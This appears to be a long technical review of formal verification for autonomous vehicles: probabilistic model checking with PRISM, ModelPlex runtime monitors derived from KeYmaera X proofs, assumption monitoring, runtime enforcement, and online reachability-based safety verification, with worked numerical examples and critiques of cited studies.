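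In the parking study, the agent chooses the action most likely to succeed, while the thesis describes a limit. These rules can lead to different decisions. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues also want the chosen action to get the vehicle to its destination quickly, but their query measures only distance to other road users. They give no formula for weighing a few seconds of delay against a small increase in risk.

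In practice, the probabilities would rarely change this much in 100 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers only 14 cm in that time, so the sensors may need several cycles to detect a change of pace. The simulated lidar also turns only five times a second, so it scans each direction every other cycle. Unless another sensor supplies newer data, some cycles will repeat the calculation with an old distance. The lidar on the real vehicle turns ten times a second, or once per cycle.

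### An error in the printed distance condition

PRISM's variables have to be whole numbers, so Al-Nuaimi and colleagues double all coordinates. A distance of 1.5 m becomes 3, and one unit is half a metre. They also replace the formula for the distance with separate comparisons of the x and y coordinates. In compact form, the printed condition for being too close is

0 < |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 1 and 0 < |y₁ − y₂| ≤ 1.

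The condition is flawed because it requires both differences to be greater than 0. If the vehicle and the pedestrian are at the same point, both differences are 0, so this doesn't count as too close. A pedestrian half a metre straight ahead doesn't count either, because the x coordinates are equal. Since the coordinates are whole numbers, the condition is true only when both differ by 1, which places the pedestrian at one of the four diagonally neighbouring points.

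A correct version would be (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² < 4, because 1 m is now two units. Nine pedestrian positions satisfy it: the vehicle's own position, the four points directly next to it and the four diagonal ones. The printed condition misses five of the nine.

The upper bound of 1 happens to be right on this grid, even though it now stands for 0.5 m instead of 1 m. If the condition allowed differences of 0, it would pick out exactly the nine positions less than 1 m away. The next closest positions are exactly 1 m away, which φ permits.

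The error could affect the published scenario. The vehicle's planned path goes through the point (0.5, 6), and one of the pedestrian's possible positions is (1, 6). If both are there at the same time, they are half a metre apart, but the printed condition doesn't count this close approach because the y coordinates are equal. If PRISM used this condition, the correct probabilities may be higher than 0.252 and 0.003. They can't be lower, because the condition only leaves out close approaches. If the error is only in the paper, the results are unaffected.

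The thesis contains the same condition, and the part of the PRISM program printed there has other inconsistencies. It limits the vehicle's forward coordinate to 12, but the planned path goes up to 18. It also seems to mix up two branches of the other driver's behaviour. The driver who continues at the same speed (probability 0.3) stops moving after one step, while the driver who stops (probability 0.1) then drives on. In the thesis's diagram of the same model, the driver who stops remains stopped. This matters because an oncoming car that keeps its speed is more dangerous than one that stops. Reproducing the 0.003 would first require finding out which version produced it.

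Even if corrected, the condition itself would not include the vehicles' size, because it represents them as points. At one stage the planned path passes the other car with 1 m between these points. That satisfies φ, but if the points are the centres of the vehicles, their bodies would overlap. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues state that the agent takes the vehicle's dimensions into account, so the coordinates may already allow for this.

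### What the probabilities depend on

PRISM calculates exactly, but the researchers set the branch probabilities by hand, based on a small number of their own recordings in car parks and on JAAD, a public dataset on how pedestrians and drivers react to each other. The agent looks up the values in a stored table. Al-Nuaimi calls this a proof of concept and warns that the values don't carry over to other driving situations. The published branch probabilities all have one decimal place, such as 0.6 or 0.3, so the third decimal place in 0.252 has little meaning.

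The models also cover only a few steps of movement. In the published diagrams, the pedestrian and the other car take at most three steps and then stay where they are, while the vehicle takes six. In the second half of its path, the vehicle may therefore pass a pedestrian who is standing still only because the model includes no further steps for them. This could make the computed risk too high or too low, depending on where the pedestrian stops.

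A probability of 0 would also mean less here than in the 2007 work, where it rules out a crash as long as the other driver obeys the traffic rules. In the parking study, it would mean only that no branch in the table leads to a close approach. A child who suddenly runs after a ball may not match any branch. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues respond that the sensors will detect the higher speed and the vehicle's rules will make it stop. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on the rules rather than the probability calculation.

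PRISM also computes the risk separately for each road user. This makes little difference in the published scenario, where the probability of coming too close to either the pedestrian or the car is at most 0.252 + 0.003 = 0.255. But suppose the vehicle has a 0.4 probability of coming too close to each of two pedestrians. If the agent compares each value separately with the limit of 0.5, both pass. If the pedestrians act independently, though, the probability of coming too close to at least one of them is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, which is over the limit.

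People in a car park often don't act independently. In the published scenario, the pedestrian may walk behind the other car, a decision that depends on where that car goes. A joint model could represent this, but it would have far more states, and each additional road user would add another clock. Separate models are easier to evaluate within 100 milliseconds.

The most important gap is in the experiments, where the published probabilities describe a single plan at a single moment. The calculation is meant for choosing between plans, but Al-Nuaimi and colleagues report no probability for an alternative, such as slowing down earlier or taking a wider line. They also don't report how often the simulated vehicle collided with something or came within 1 m of it over many complete drives. So it is unclear whether the PRISM check makes the vehicle any safer than the 3 m and 6 m zones do on their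 own. Its main benefit might be a smoother ride, if the agent avoids some situations where the zones would force the vehicle to stop.

Running the same simulated scenes with and without the check would answer this. Researchers could also test the probabilities by collecting many situations with a predicted risk of about 0.25 and counting how often the vehicle comes within 1 m. For this test, the vehicle would have to follow its plan and ignore the zones, as it does in the model. Otherwise it would brake before many of the predicted close approaches, and even correct predictions would look too pessimistic.

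## Checking at runtime that the proofs still apply

In the parking vehicle, the proofs made in advance and the probabilities computed on the road concern separate questions, but the two stages can be linked more closely. A safety proof about a vehicle has the form "if these assumptions hold, the vehicle is safe". A theorem prover can prove this statement before the drive, and a monitor can check during the drive whether the assumptions hold.

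Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that assumptions about the environment can be confirmed only once the system is in use, because the environment isn't fixed until then. They also found that the monitor itself needs a proof, because it receives its data through input software that may change the format. They therefore verify beforehand that an alarm corresponds to a broken assumption.

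### A braking car as a hybrid program

In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive the monitor from the same model that they prove safe. The model is a hybrid program, which combines a controller's discrete decisions with the vehicle's continuous motion. They write it in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for such programs, and use the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle. Its speed is v and the gap is d. It can brake at B and accelerate at up to A, and it makes a new decision at least every T seconds. One cycle is

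a := \*; ?safe(a); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0, t ≤ T}

or in words: pick any acceleration a, discard it unless it passes the test safe(a), reset the clock, and let the car move for up to T seconds without rolling backwards. Because the program picks *any* acceleration, the proof does not depend on how the real controller makes its choice. The controller can even be a neural network, as in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), which models two cars on a single straight lane.

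The test always allows full braking. It allows any other acceleration between −B and A if the car would not come to a stop before the end of the cycle and

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2B.

This is the gap formula from the car park, except that the obstacle stands still and the car may change speed during the cycle. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) uses the same kind of test. An ordinary controller requests an acceleration, and a safety controller compares the gap with the minimal safe distance for one cycle.

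The safety claim for the example is

d ≥ v²/2B → [cycle\*] d ≥ 0

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of", and the star means any number of repetitions. So if the car starts with enough room to brake, it never hits the obstacle, however long it drives.

The prover can't try every number of cycles, so it needs an invariant, a condition that stays true from one cycle to the next. Here the invariant is d ≥ v²/2B, which means the car can still stop in time. The proof must show that the invariant holds at the start, that one cycle preserves it, and that it implies d ≥ 0. Only the second part takes any work. Under full braking, the gap and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, so the invariant still holds. With any other permitted acceleration, the spare distance shrinks steadily during the cycle, and the test has already confirmed that enough will be left at the end.

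In an invented example, the car drives at 10 m/s (22 mph) with a gap of 11.2 m. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and each reasoning cycle lasts a tenth of a second.

| Requested acceleration | Distance in this cycle | Braking distance afterwards | Gap needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 m/s² | 1.01 m | 10.40 m | 11.41 m | rejected |
| 0 | 1.00 m | 10.00 m | 11.00 m | accepted |
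| −5 m/s² | 0.98 m | 9.03 m | 10.00 m | accepted |

The car may hold its speed but not accelerate. If it holds its speed, the gap one cycle later is 10.2 m, and then only braking at about 4 m/s² or harder passes the test.

### Turning the proof into a monitor

Mitsch and Platzer compare each decision and each movement with what the model allows, because monitoring the safety condition d ≥ 0 or the invariant would raise the alarm too late. The safety condition is simpler to monitor, but it fails only when the car crashes. Once the invariant fails, full braking no longer stops the car in time.

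The safety proof covers every run of the model, so the monitor only has to establish whether *at least one* run leads from the previous readings to the current ones. Differential dynamic logic has a second pair of brackets, ⟨ ⟩, for stating that such a run exists. KeYmaera X tries to prove that one always exists. The proof fails because most pairs of readings do not fit the model, but the attempt leaves a set of arithmetic conditions on the old and new values, which become the monitor. All the difficult algebra is done before the drive, so the software only has to insert numbers into a formula on the road.

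ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. The controller monitor makes the comparison in the table above before a command reaches the actuators. If it rejects the command, it substitutes a fallback that the proof covers, which in the example is full braking.

The model monitor checks whether the car then moved as predicted. After t seconds at acceleration a, a car that was moving at speed v should be moving at v + at, and the gap should have shrunk by vt + at²/2. The monitor also checks that the cycle took no longer than T. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the car starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive readings passes, the car is safe at each reading.

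Suppose the car brakes fully at a gap of 10.2 m, but the road is wet and it slows at only 3 m/s². After one cycle the speed should be 9.5 m/s, but the sensors measure 9.7 m/s. The model monitor raises an alarm, but by then the car would need 9.4 m to stop even on a dry road, and the gap is 9.2 m. If the road stays wet, the car hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s.

The prediction monitor is meant to prevent this. It uses an assumed limit on how far the real motion can deviate from the model, and rejects any command that could break the invariant within the next cycle. If the real acceleration can differ from the command by up to 2 m/s², a command to hold speed at the original gap of 11.2 m might result in an acceleration of 2 m/s². That would require a gap of 11.41 m, so the car brakes one cycle earlier.

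That extra cycle does not keep the car safe if the road stays wet and the brakes keep delivering only 3 m/s², because the spare distance runs out in the fourth cycle, less than half a second later. The designer has to include the weaker braking in the model, and the car then needs a gap of 17.7 m instead of 11 m to hold 10 m/s for another cycle. Mitsch and Platzer state that no monitor can guarantee safety if the real vehicle may deviate from the model without limit.

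Measured speeds always deviate slightly from predicted ones, so a monitor built from an ideal model would keep triggering the fallback. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add known tolerances to the model, such as a bound u on the difference between a measured value and the true one. If the measured gap of 11.2 m could be 0.3 m too long, the car has to assume 10.9 m and may no longer hold its speed.

Because the monitor is software, rounding errors could make it accept a command it should reject. To prevent this, Mitsch and Platzer compute with intervals guaranteed to contain the exact value. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project page on the tool VeriPhy, describes proofs in a second theorem prover that this interval arithmetic is correct. It also describes a verified program that checks proofs exported from KeYmaera X.

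### Autoware's controller against a simpler model

Ishii applied this approach by hand to Autoware's path-following controller. The planned path is a series of waypoints, each with a position and a target speed. The controller's exact formulas are too complicated for KeYmaera X, so Ishii adapted an existing model of a ground robot.

In this model, the vehicle drives towards a single waypoint and may choose any curvature and acceleration that satisfy certain constraints. There are three groups of them:

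- *Init* states the conditions under which the model applies at the start.
- *Feas* requires the waypoint to lie close to the arc along which the car is steering. If the car is steering straight ahead, for example, the waypoint may be at most a distance ε to the side.
- *Go* limits the acceleration, here to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. It also requires the car to be within the permitted range around the target speed or to have enough road left to get there. A car at 5 m/s that has to come within 0.8 m/s of a target of 8 m/s needs about 9 m.

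Ishii proved two properties in KeYmaera X. The safety property is that the car stays close to its arc and has a permitted speed whenever it is within ε of the waypoint. The liveness property is that as long as the car is moving and the waypoint lies ahead, at least one sequence of control commands takes it there at a permitted speed. "Safe" here means only that the car stays on course, since the model contains no other road users. Ishii leaves collision avoidance to future work.

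To find out how often Autoware fits the model, Ishii generated 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo and ran each in two simulators, a lightweight one that comes with Autoware and AWSIM, which has a physics engine. A script then went through the recorded logs. It started a new window at every fiftieth control step, followed the car until it reached or passed its waypoint, and checked the constraints at each step. With a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the windows divided as follows:

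| Outcome | Lightweight simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Start does not satisfy *Init* | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Every constraint met, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Every constraint met, target missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Constraint broken, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Constraint broken, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The liveness proof guarantees that a suitable sequence of commands exists, but not that Autoware's controller will pick it. A car that stands still 20 m before its waypoint could satisfy every constraint indefinitely and never arrive. The most striking result, that Autoware always arrived when it met the constraints, is therefore an empirical finding. It comes from more than 2,200 windows in the lightweight simulator and more than 1,500 in AWSIM.

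Finding no misses in 2,200 windows would be compatible with a true miss rate of a little over 0.1 per cent even if those windows were independent. They are not, because they can overlap and many come from the same route. Ishii also excluded windows in which the recording did not cover the whole way to the target, so the count might omit a car that stopped short permanently. Some tasks produced no logs because planning or control failed, 7 in the lightweight simulator and 19 in AWSIM.

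The proofs do not cover the remaining windows, about one in six in the lightweight simulator and more than one in five in AWSIM. The car was not necessarily in danger in these windows, since a window counts as a miss even if the car passes within 0.3 m of its waypoint. But if every broken constraint triggered a fallback, there would be fallbacks in 7 to 12 per cent of windows, including some in which the car would have reached the target anyway.

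The result also depends on the tolerance. At 0.05 m, the share of windows that met every constraint and reached the target falls to 63.9 per cent in the lightweight simulator and 43.7 per cent in AWSIM. Ishii concludes that Autoware is actually accurate to within 0.2 to 0.4 m and 0.8 m/s. The monitor therefore also measures Autoware's accuracy, which is arguably its more useful role while it only reads logs. Ishii considers it light enough to run during the drive, but has not yet used it to correct the car.

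### Assumptions about drivers and surroundings

In a proof about an agent program, the programmer can rule out some combinations of percepts to keep the number of states down. The proof then applies only if those combinations never occur.

In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) use the same description of the environment for model checking and runtime monitoring. It determines which percepts the model checker tries, and the monitor compares the percepts that actually arrive against it. Their example is a cruise-control agent with four percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. They wanted to prove that once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe to accelerate again or that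 it is braking.

Without assumptions, the proof took 949 states and about 20 minutes. The researchers then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once. This reduced the proof to 355 states and less than 5 minutes.

The assumption matters more in a second version of the agent, which never overrides the driver. The property is now false without the assumption, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from ever braking, but the model checker proves it when the assumption is included. In a motorway simulator, the researchers accelerated in unsafe conditions and caused a crash. The monitor logged the violated assumption at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, which showed that the proof, though still correct, no longer applied to that drive.

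In a larger study, *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (2021), Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues let programmers write such assumptions in near-English, for example that when the car believes the driver is accelerating, it believes it is safe. When they tested a simulated Mars rover, the model checker ran out of memory without assumptions but finished in 51 seconds with them. A program of that size can be proved correct only with assumptions, which makes it hard to do without a monitor that checks them at runtime.

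Programmers can also let software find the assumption. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how to compute the weakest assumption about a neural network's outputs under which the rest of the system satisfies its safety property. "Weakest" means it rules out no more outputs than necessary. Proving that the network always meets this assumption is infeasible, so a monitor checks the network's outputs as they appear.

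A broken assumption does not always lead to harm. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) describes a service robot with a proof of passive safety, meaning that the robot is never moving when a collision occurs. In simulation, the monitored robot also remained safe in some situations that the proof's assumptions did not cover.

Some assumptions are harder to monitor than others. For their search robot, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that the person stands still and that the sensors are correct. A monitor can easily detect that the person has moved, but it can't detect a wrong sensor reading if that sensor is its only source of data.

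### Correcting a command as well as reporting it

The monitor in the cruise-control example records the unsafe acceleration but does not stop it. Ferrando and colleagues suggest several responses for a car on the road, such as handing control to a human or to a fail-safe system. Runtime enforcement builds the response into the checking software. An enforcer between the controller and the vehicle changes commands that would break the property. ModelPlex does a simple form of this by replacing a rejected command with braking.

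Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, built an enforcer for adaptive cruise control that can suppress a command, delay it, or insert one of its own. The car has to stay more than 10 m behind another car that drives at a constant 50 km/h. It starts 95 m behind at 36 km/h, with a faulty controller that issues a command once a second and would eventually break the limit. The enforcer changes its commands four times:

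| Time | Gap | Controller's command | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 99 m | accelerate | delays it until 1.29 s, when the gap reaches 100 m |
| 5.22 s | 100 m | none | inserts "cruise" |
| 9 s | 79 m | accelerate | suppresses it |
| 10.67 s | 70 m | none | inserts "decelerate" |

After 15 seconds the gap is still 56 m and the two cars have almost the same speed. Two of the corrections fall between the controller's commands, when a check that only accepts or rejects commands would have had nothing to examine. The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per command on average, measured on a computer rather than in a vehicle.

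Sarwar and colleagues require the enforcer to leave a command alone if the command keeps the property true. But the property is stricter than "more than 10 m", because they express it as a state machine that permits acceleration only above 100 m and cruising only above 70 m. When the enforcer suppresses the command at 9 seconds, the car is driving at 19 m/s. Their own formula gives a safe speed at that distance of about 32 m/s, or 25 m/s with the gentler braking used in this example. So the enforcer intervenes as little as the state machine allows, which is still much more than the 10 m rule requires.

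A mistake in the property has worse consequences in an enforcer than in a monitor that only reports. If a threshold is too strict, the monitor fills a log with false alarms, but the enforcer slows a car in moving traffic. An enforcer also needs a proof in advance that it can always find a correction. Sarwar and colleagues call a property enforceable only if every permitted state offers at least one action that leads to another permitted state.

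### Why the second check isn't redundant

Checking a braking rule ten times a second is useful even if KeYmaera X has already proved it, because the proof and the runtime check find different errors.

Suppose the programmer forgets that the car keeps moving until its next decision, and writes the rule as d ≥ v²/2B. At 10 m/s with a gap of 10.2 m, the rule permits the car to hold its speed, since it needs only 10 m to stop. A tenth of a second later the gap is 9.2 m. A monitor with the same rule accepts the first request and raises the alarm one cycle later, too late for full braking to prevent a collision at about 3 m/s. Attempting the proof exposes the error before anyone drives the car, because the rule can hold at the start of a cycle and be violated by the end. Only a proof done in advance covers every combination of speed and gap, including those that no test drive has reached, and can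 establish that the fallback works from every state in which the monitor might trigger it.

No advance proof about the model can reveal a worn brake, a driver who presses the wrong pedal, or a decision that takes 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1 because the computer is overloaded. In the example, the car travels an extra 2 m during that delay. ModelPlex also catches programming errors in the real controller, whose code is not part of the model. The gap between model and code is smaller for agent programs that Agent Java PathFinder has checked, because it runs their actual code.

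Both stages can miss an error in the model they share. In differential dynamic logic, a safety proof does not cover runs that fail a test in the model. If the braking model ended each cycle with the test "the gap is greater than zero", the proof would exclude every run with a crash, and KeYmaera X would prove that even a controller that always accelerates is safe. A monitor derived from this model would accept every acceleration up to the last cycle and report a mismatch only when the gap reached zero, too late to prevent the crash. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) identifies two modelling errors that can let a faulty controller pass as safe, and gives conditions the designer can prove to rule out both.

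## Safety proofs renewed in every planning cycle

KeYmaera X proves a braking rule once, for every speed and gap that the model allows. This works well for one car approaching one obstacle, but a junction with two cars, a cyclist and a pedestrian needs a different model. Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, point out that people usually have to adapt such proofs to new situations by hand. A vehicle can instead prove, in every planning cycle, only that one planned path, starting from the positions and speeds it has just measured, cannot end in a collision that the vehicle causes.

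In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) renew the safety proof in every planning cycle by testing whether the area the vehicle might occupy ever overlaps the area other road users might occupy.

### Everywhere another road user could be

Pek and colleagues define the reachable set of a road user at time r, in slightly shortened form, as

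R(r) = { χ(r, x(0), u) : x(0) ∈ X⁰, u(t) ∈ U for all t from 0 to r }

Here X⁰ contains all the starting states that fit the measurements, since no sensor is exact. U contains everything the road user can do at any moment, such as braking at up to 8 m/s². χ is the state that results from a starting state x(0) and a sequence of actions u. A state includes speed and direction as well as position, but the collision check only needs the occupancy set O(t), which is the ground that the road user's body might cover.

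A car travelling at speed v that doesn't steer, brake or accelerate moves a distance vt in t seconds. If maximum acceleration a is the only limit, the car can use those controls to end up anywhere within ½at² of that point. With a = 8 m/s², the radius is 4 m after one second, 16 m after two and 64 m after four, so within a few seconds the circle covers the whole road.

Traffic rules and physics make the area smaller. Althoff and Dolan assume that other drivers do not reverse, leave the road or enter a lane meant for oncoming traffic, and that they exceed the speed limit by no more than a set percentage. Engine power and tyre grip limit them further. The software computes a separate area for each group of limits and keeps only the part that all the areas share. If a programmer leaves out a rule, the area grows and the check becomes stricter but remains valid. Developers can therefore start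 with a few rules and add those of a particular country later.

The software also removes rules while driving. If a pedestrian crosses where there is no crossing, the software no longer assumes that this pedestrian stays on pavements and crossings. If a car's reversing lights come on, the software no longer assumes that this car only drives forwards.

### Testing for overlap

The vehicle's own position is also uncertain, because wind, potholes and sensor noise push it off its planned path. Althoff and Dolan account for this by computing a reachable set for the vehicle as well, from a model of its steering, tyres and controller. A fixed safety margin would work poorly because, as they note, a vehicle can deviate by more than a metre in a sharp evasive manoeuvre, but even a smaller margin could stop it from creeping through a narrow gap between parked cars.

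A plan that lasts until time T passes if

O_vehicle(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅ for all t from 0 to T

or in words: at no moment do the two areas have a point in common. The areas may cover the same ground at different times, so the vehicle can drive through a spot that a cyclist has certainly left. To cover every moment, the software divides time into intervals, here of a hundredth of a second, and computes all the ground that each road user might cover during each interval. If it checked only single instants, it could miss a collision between two of them.

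Nobody can compute these sets exactly for a realistic car model, so the software again makes them slightly too large and may reject a safe plan.

Althoff and Dolan tried this with a car that swerved round an obstacle into the oncoming lane and back at 7.5 m/s (17 mph). The obstacle and the other traffic were simulated. The plan passed verification when an oncoming vehicle started 110 to 120 m away but failed when it started 85 to 95 m away, in which case the car had to follow an older plan that ended in a stop behind the obstacle. In a third case the plan passed at first, but the oncoming vehicle left its lane after 5.9 seconds. The software then dropped the assumption that the vehicle would keep to its lane, and verified a new plan that stopped the car before the other vehicle could reach it.

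### The argument by induction

One successful check protects the car only until the end of the plan. For the car to stay safe for a whole journey, every plan must end in a state from which the car can remain safe indefinitely. Each verified plan therefore begins by following the path that the ordinary planner chose for comfort and progress, and ends with a fail-safe trajectory.

Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, proves by induction that this is enough:

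- **Start.** The car is standing in a safe place. Its first fail-safe trajectory is simply to stay there.
- **Each cycle.** Suppose the car is following a verified plan. If the software verifies both the first part of a new plan and a new fail-safe ending before the cycle ends, the car switches to the new plan. Otherwise it continues with the old plan, including its fail-safe ending. In both cases it is still following a verified plan.

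Since the first cycle starts safely and every cycle passes this condition on to the next, the car is safe in all of them. The condition "the car has a verified way to a safe state" has the same role as the invariant in the braking proof. Four cycles could go like this:

| Cycle | Result of the check | What the car does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | plan 1 passes | drives the first part of plan 1 |
| 2 | plan 2 passes | drives the first part of plan 2 |
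| 3 | plan 3 fails or is late | starts the fail-safe ending of plan 2 |
| 4 | plan 4 passes | leaves the fail-safe trajectory and drives the first part of plan 4 |

A late result has the same effect as a failed check, because the program stores a new plan only if the check finishes before the plan is due to start. The car need not recheck the old ending in cycle 3, because the prediction in cycle 2 already allowed for every lawful move other road users could make.

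The planner keeps working while the car follows a fail-safe trajectory, so an intervention may be no more than brief braking. Pek and Althoff also start the fail-safe trajectory at the last point on the intended path from which they can guarantee a safe escape. They call the time left until that point the time-to-react.

The proof depends on what counts as a safe final state. Under Pek's recursive definition, a state is safe if a collision-free path leads from it to another safe state. To find such states quickly, the software looks for ones in which the vehicle is stopped in a permitted place, has a large enough gap to the vehicle ahead, or has enough room to swerve into the next lane.

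### A safe following distance in one formula

The gap to the vehicle ahead needs no reachable sets, because a formula gives it directly. The best-known version belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017:

d = vᵣρ + aρ²/2 + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max

The rear car drives at vᵣ and the front car at v_f. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, b_max, while the rear car accelerates at rate a throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at only b_min. If the calculated distance is negative, the required distance is zero.

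Let both cars drive at 15 m/s (34 mph), with an acceleration of 2 m/s², a minimum braking of 4 m/s² and a maximum braking of 8 m/s²:

| | Response time 0.5 s | Response time 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, during the response | 7.75 m | 9.36 m |
| Rear car, while braking | 32.00 m | 32.81 m |
| Front car, while braking | 14.06 m | 14.06 m |
| Required gap | 25.7 m | 28.1 m |

The extra tenth of a second adds 2.4 m to the gap, although a car at 15 m/s covers only 1.5 m in that time. The rest comes from assuming that the rear car is still accelerating, so it travels further and then brakes from a higher speed. The braking assumption has an even larger effect. If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², the gap for a response time of 0.5 seconds grows from 25.7 m to 36.4 m.

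Pek and Althoff use a similar formula but assume that the rear car holds its speed while it reacts, which gives a gap of 21.6 m instead of 25.7 m. They also compute the gap needed for swerving. With their limits of 0.3 seconds for steering delay and 8 m/s² for sideways acceleration, a car at 15 m/s can still move into a free neighbouring lane from about 6 m behind a car that brakes at 8 m/s².

A computer can evaluate such a formula almost instantly, but this one covers only a car following another in the same lane. RSS has further rules, such as those for distances to the side. Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on other people following common-sense rules, which they may not do, and that it has no formal specification to verify a trajectory against. The first objection applies at least partly to their own method, since its guarantee assumes that others obey the law.

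### Planners that ignore the traffic

The induction argument does not depend on how the planner chooses its paths, so researchers can test the safety layer by pairing it with a bad planner.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff, 2020) applied this method to critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The aim was legal safety, which means the vehicle never causes an accident while others obey the law. One of the planners tested had no information about other road users, yet the vehicle executed only safe trajectories. This is good evidence that the verification layer does not depend on a sensible planner. The evidence for safety in real traffic is weaker, because people in a recording can't react when the simulated car behaves differently from the original car.

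Pek's dissertation describes a similar test with a lane-changing agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). When the agent was free to choose any action, it crashed in nine of ten simulations, after 30 to 412 seconds. When a safety layer limited it to verified actions, it never caused a collision. The comparison may somewhat overstate the layer's benefit. Pek notes that an agent trained with the layer does not have to learn to avoid collisions, so it may drive worse without the layer than an agent that had to learn this itself.

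The same kind of layer can sit behind a language model that chooses manoeuvres, as in *SanDRA* (2025).

### What the guarantee assumes

Althoff and Dolan assume that the sensors detect every relevant road user, that the models include everything the vehicle and other road users might actually do, that all errors stay within their bounds, and that other road users obey the traffic rules until the software detects a violation.

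The first assumption fails if a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, unless the software adds possible hidden road users to its prediction. It can also fail for the planner and the safety layer at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, a collection of comments on the 2020 study, the software safety researcher John McDermid points out that both probably use the same sensors. If these sensors detect two vehicles as one, the planner may choose a path through the second vehicle and the safety layer will approve it.

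The models may also be too narrow. Pek and Althoff limit pedestrians to a speed of 2 m/s and an acceleration of 0.6 m/s². Under these limits, a person starting from standstill moves at most 0.3 m in the first second and 1.2 m in the first two. A running child is much faster, so a proof with these values does not cover a child running into the road. Larger values would, but they would also make the car slow down for people waiting at the kerb.

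Bounds on errors raise a similar problem. For position and heading, Althoff and Dolan use three standard deviations of the sensor noise, which contain 99.7 per cent of readings if the noise follows a normal distribution. At ten independent readings a second, the error in each quantity would exceed its bound about once every 37 seconds. This rarely matters when there is plenty of room, but it means the guarantee is not absolute. Althoff and Dolan also leave for future work the extensive test drives needed to confirm that their bounds on disturbances such as bad tarmac are large enough.

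The most controversial assumption is that other drivers obey traffic rules. If a driver breaks a rule, the software from then on enlarges the area it predicts that driver could occupy, but the stored fail-safe trajectory was computed on the assumption that the driver would obey. The induction argument then no longer guarantees a fail-safe trajectory, and the car has to look for one under the new assumption. In Althoff and Dolan's third case it found one, but it might not have if the oncoming vehicle had been closer.

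Legal safety also does not cover some accidents. Pek and Althoff ignore the vehicles behind the car when planning within its own lane, because the law requires those vehicles to keep their distance. If a sudden fail-safe stop leads to a rear-end collision, the car has still met the specification. Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist, objects that standing still is sometimes dangerous, for example on a motorway. Ron Chrisley, a cognitive scientist, adds that it will be "of cold comfort" to victims' families that the car did not strictly cause an accident it could have avoided.

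### Is the car too cautious?

The transport researcher Benjamin Heydecker expects the method to lead to low speeds and stop-go driving. He cites an example from the 2020 study in which a car steers around a pedestrian on the pavement in case the pedestrian steps into the road. McDermid notes that in one of the published scenes the vehicle would be on a fail-safe path more than half the time, which could make it a nuisance to others and possibly a danger.

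Pek and Althoff's 2021 study gives the most detailed reply. They recorded a human driver on a 17 km route near Munich in afternoon traffic. Afterwards, they tested whether their software would have approved what the driver was doing. On the drive with the most interventions out of four, it rejected 101 of 6,157 attempts, or 1.64 per cent. They then examined each rejection:

| Reason for the rejection | Attempts | Their judgement |
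|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| Uncertain data about the surroundings | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | unjustified |
| Optimisation program failed | 14 | unjustified |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | unjustified |

If the attempts were evenly spaced, the rejections would add up to about 23 seconds of a 23-minute drive. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent. These figures are compatible with McDermid's, because the 2020 study used critical situations and the Munich drives were ordinary commutes.

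The results are evidence against the claim that the method makes normal driving impossible, though less complete evidence than the 1.64 per cent figure suggests. The human driver had the right of way on most of the route, so a route with more give-way junctions might produce more rejections. The 18 rejections for uncertain data are also debatable. The software was right to reject plans it could not verify, but the road may have been clear. If those rejections are counted as unnecessary, the total is 72 of the 101 interventions. The software never controlled the car, so there is no evidence of how drivers behind it would have reacted to the braking.

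Adding right-of-way rules to the prediction would probably remove many of the 33 rejections in that row, but the guarantee would no longer cover oncoming drivers who fail to give way. Every traffic rule in the prediction similarly makes driving smoother but limits the guarantee to road users who follow that rule.

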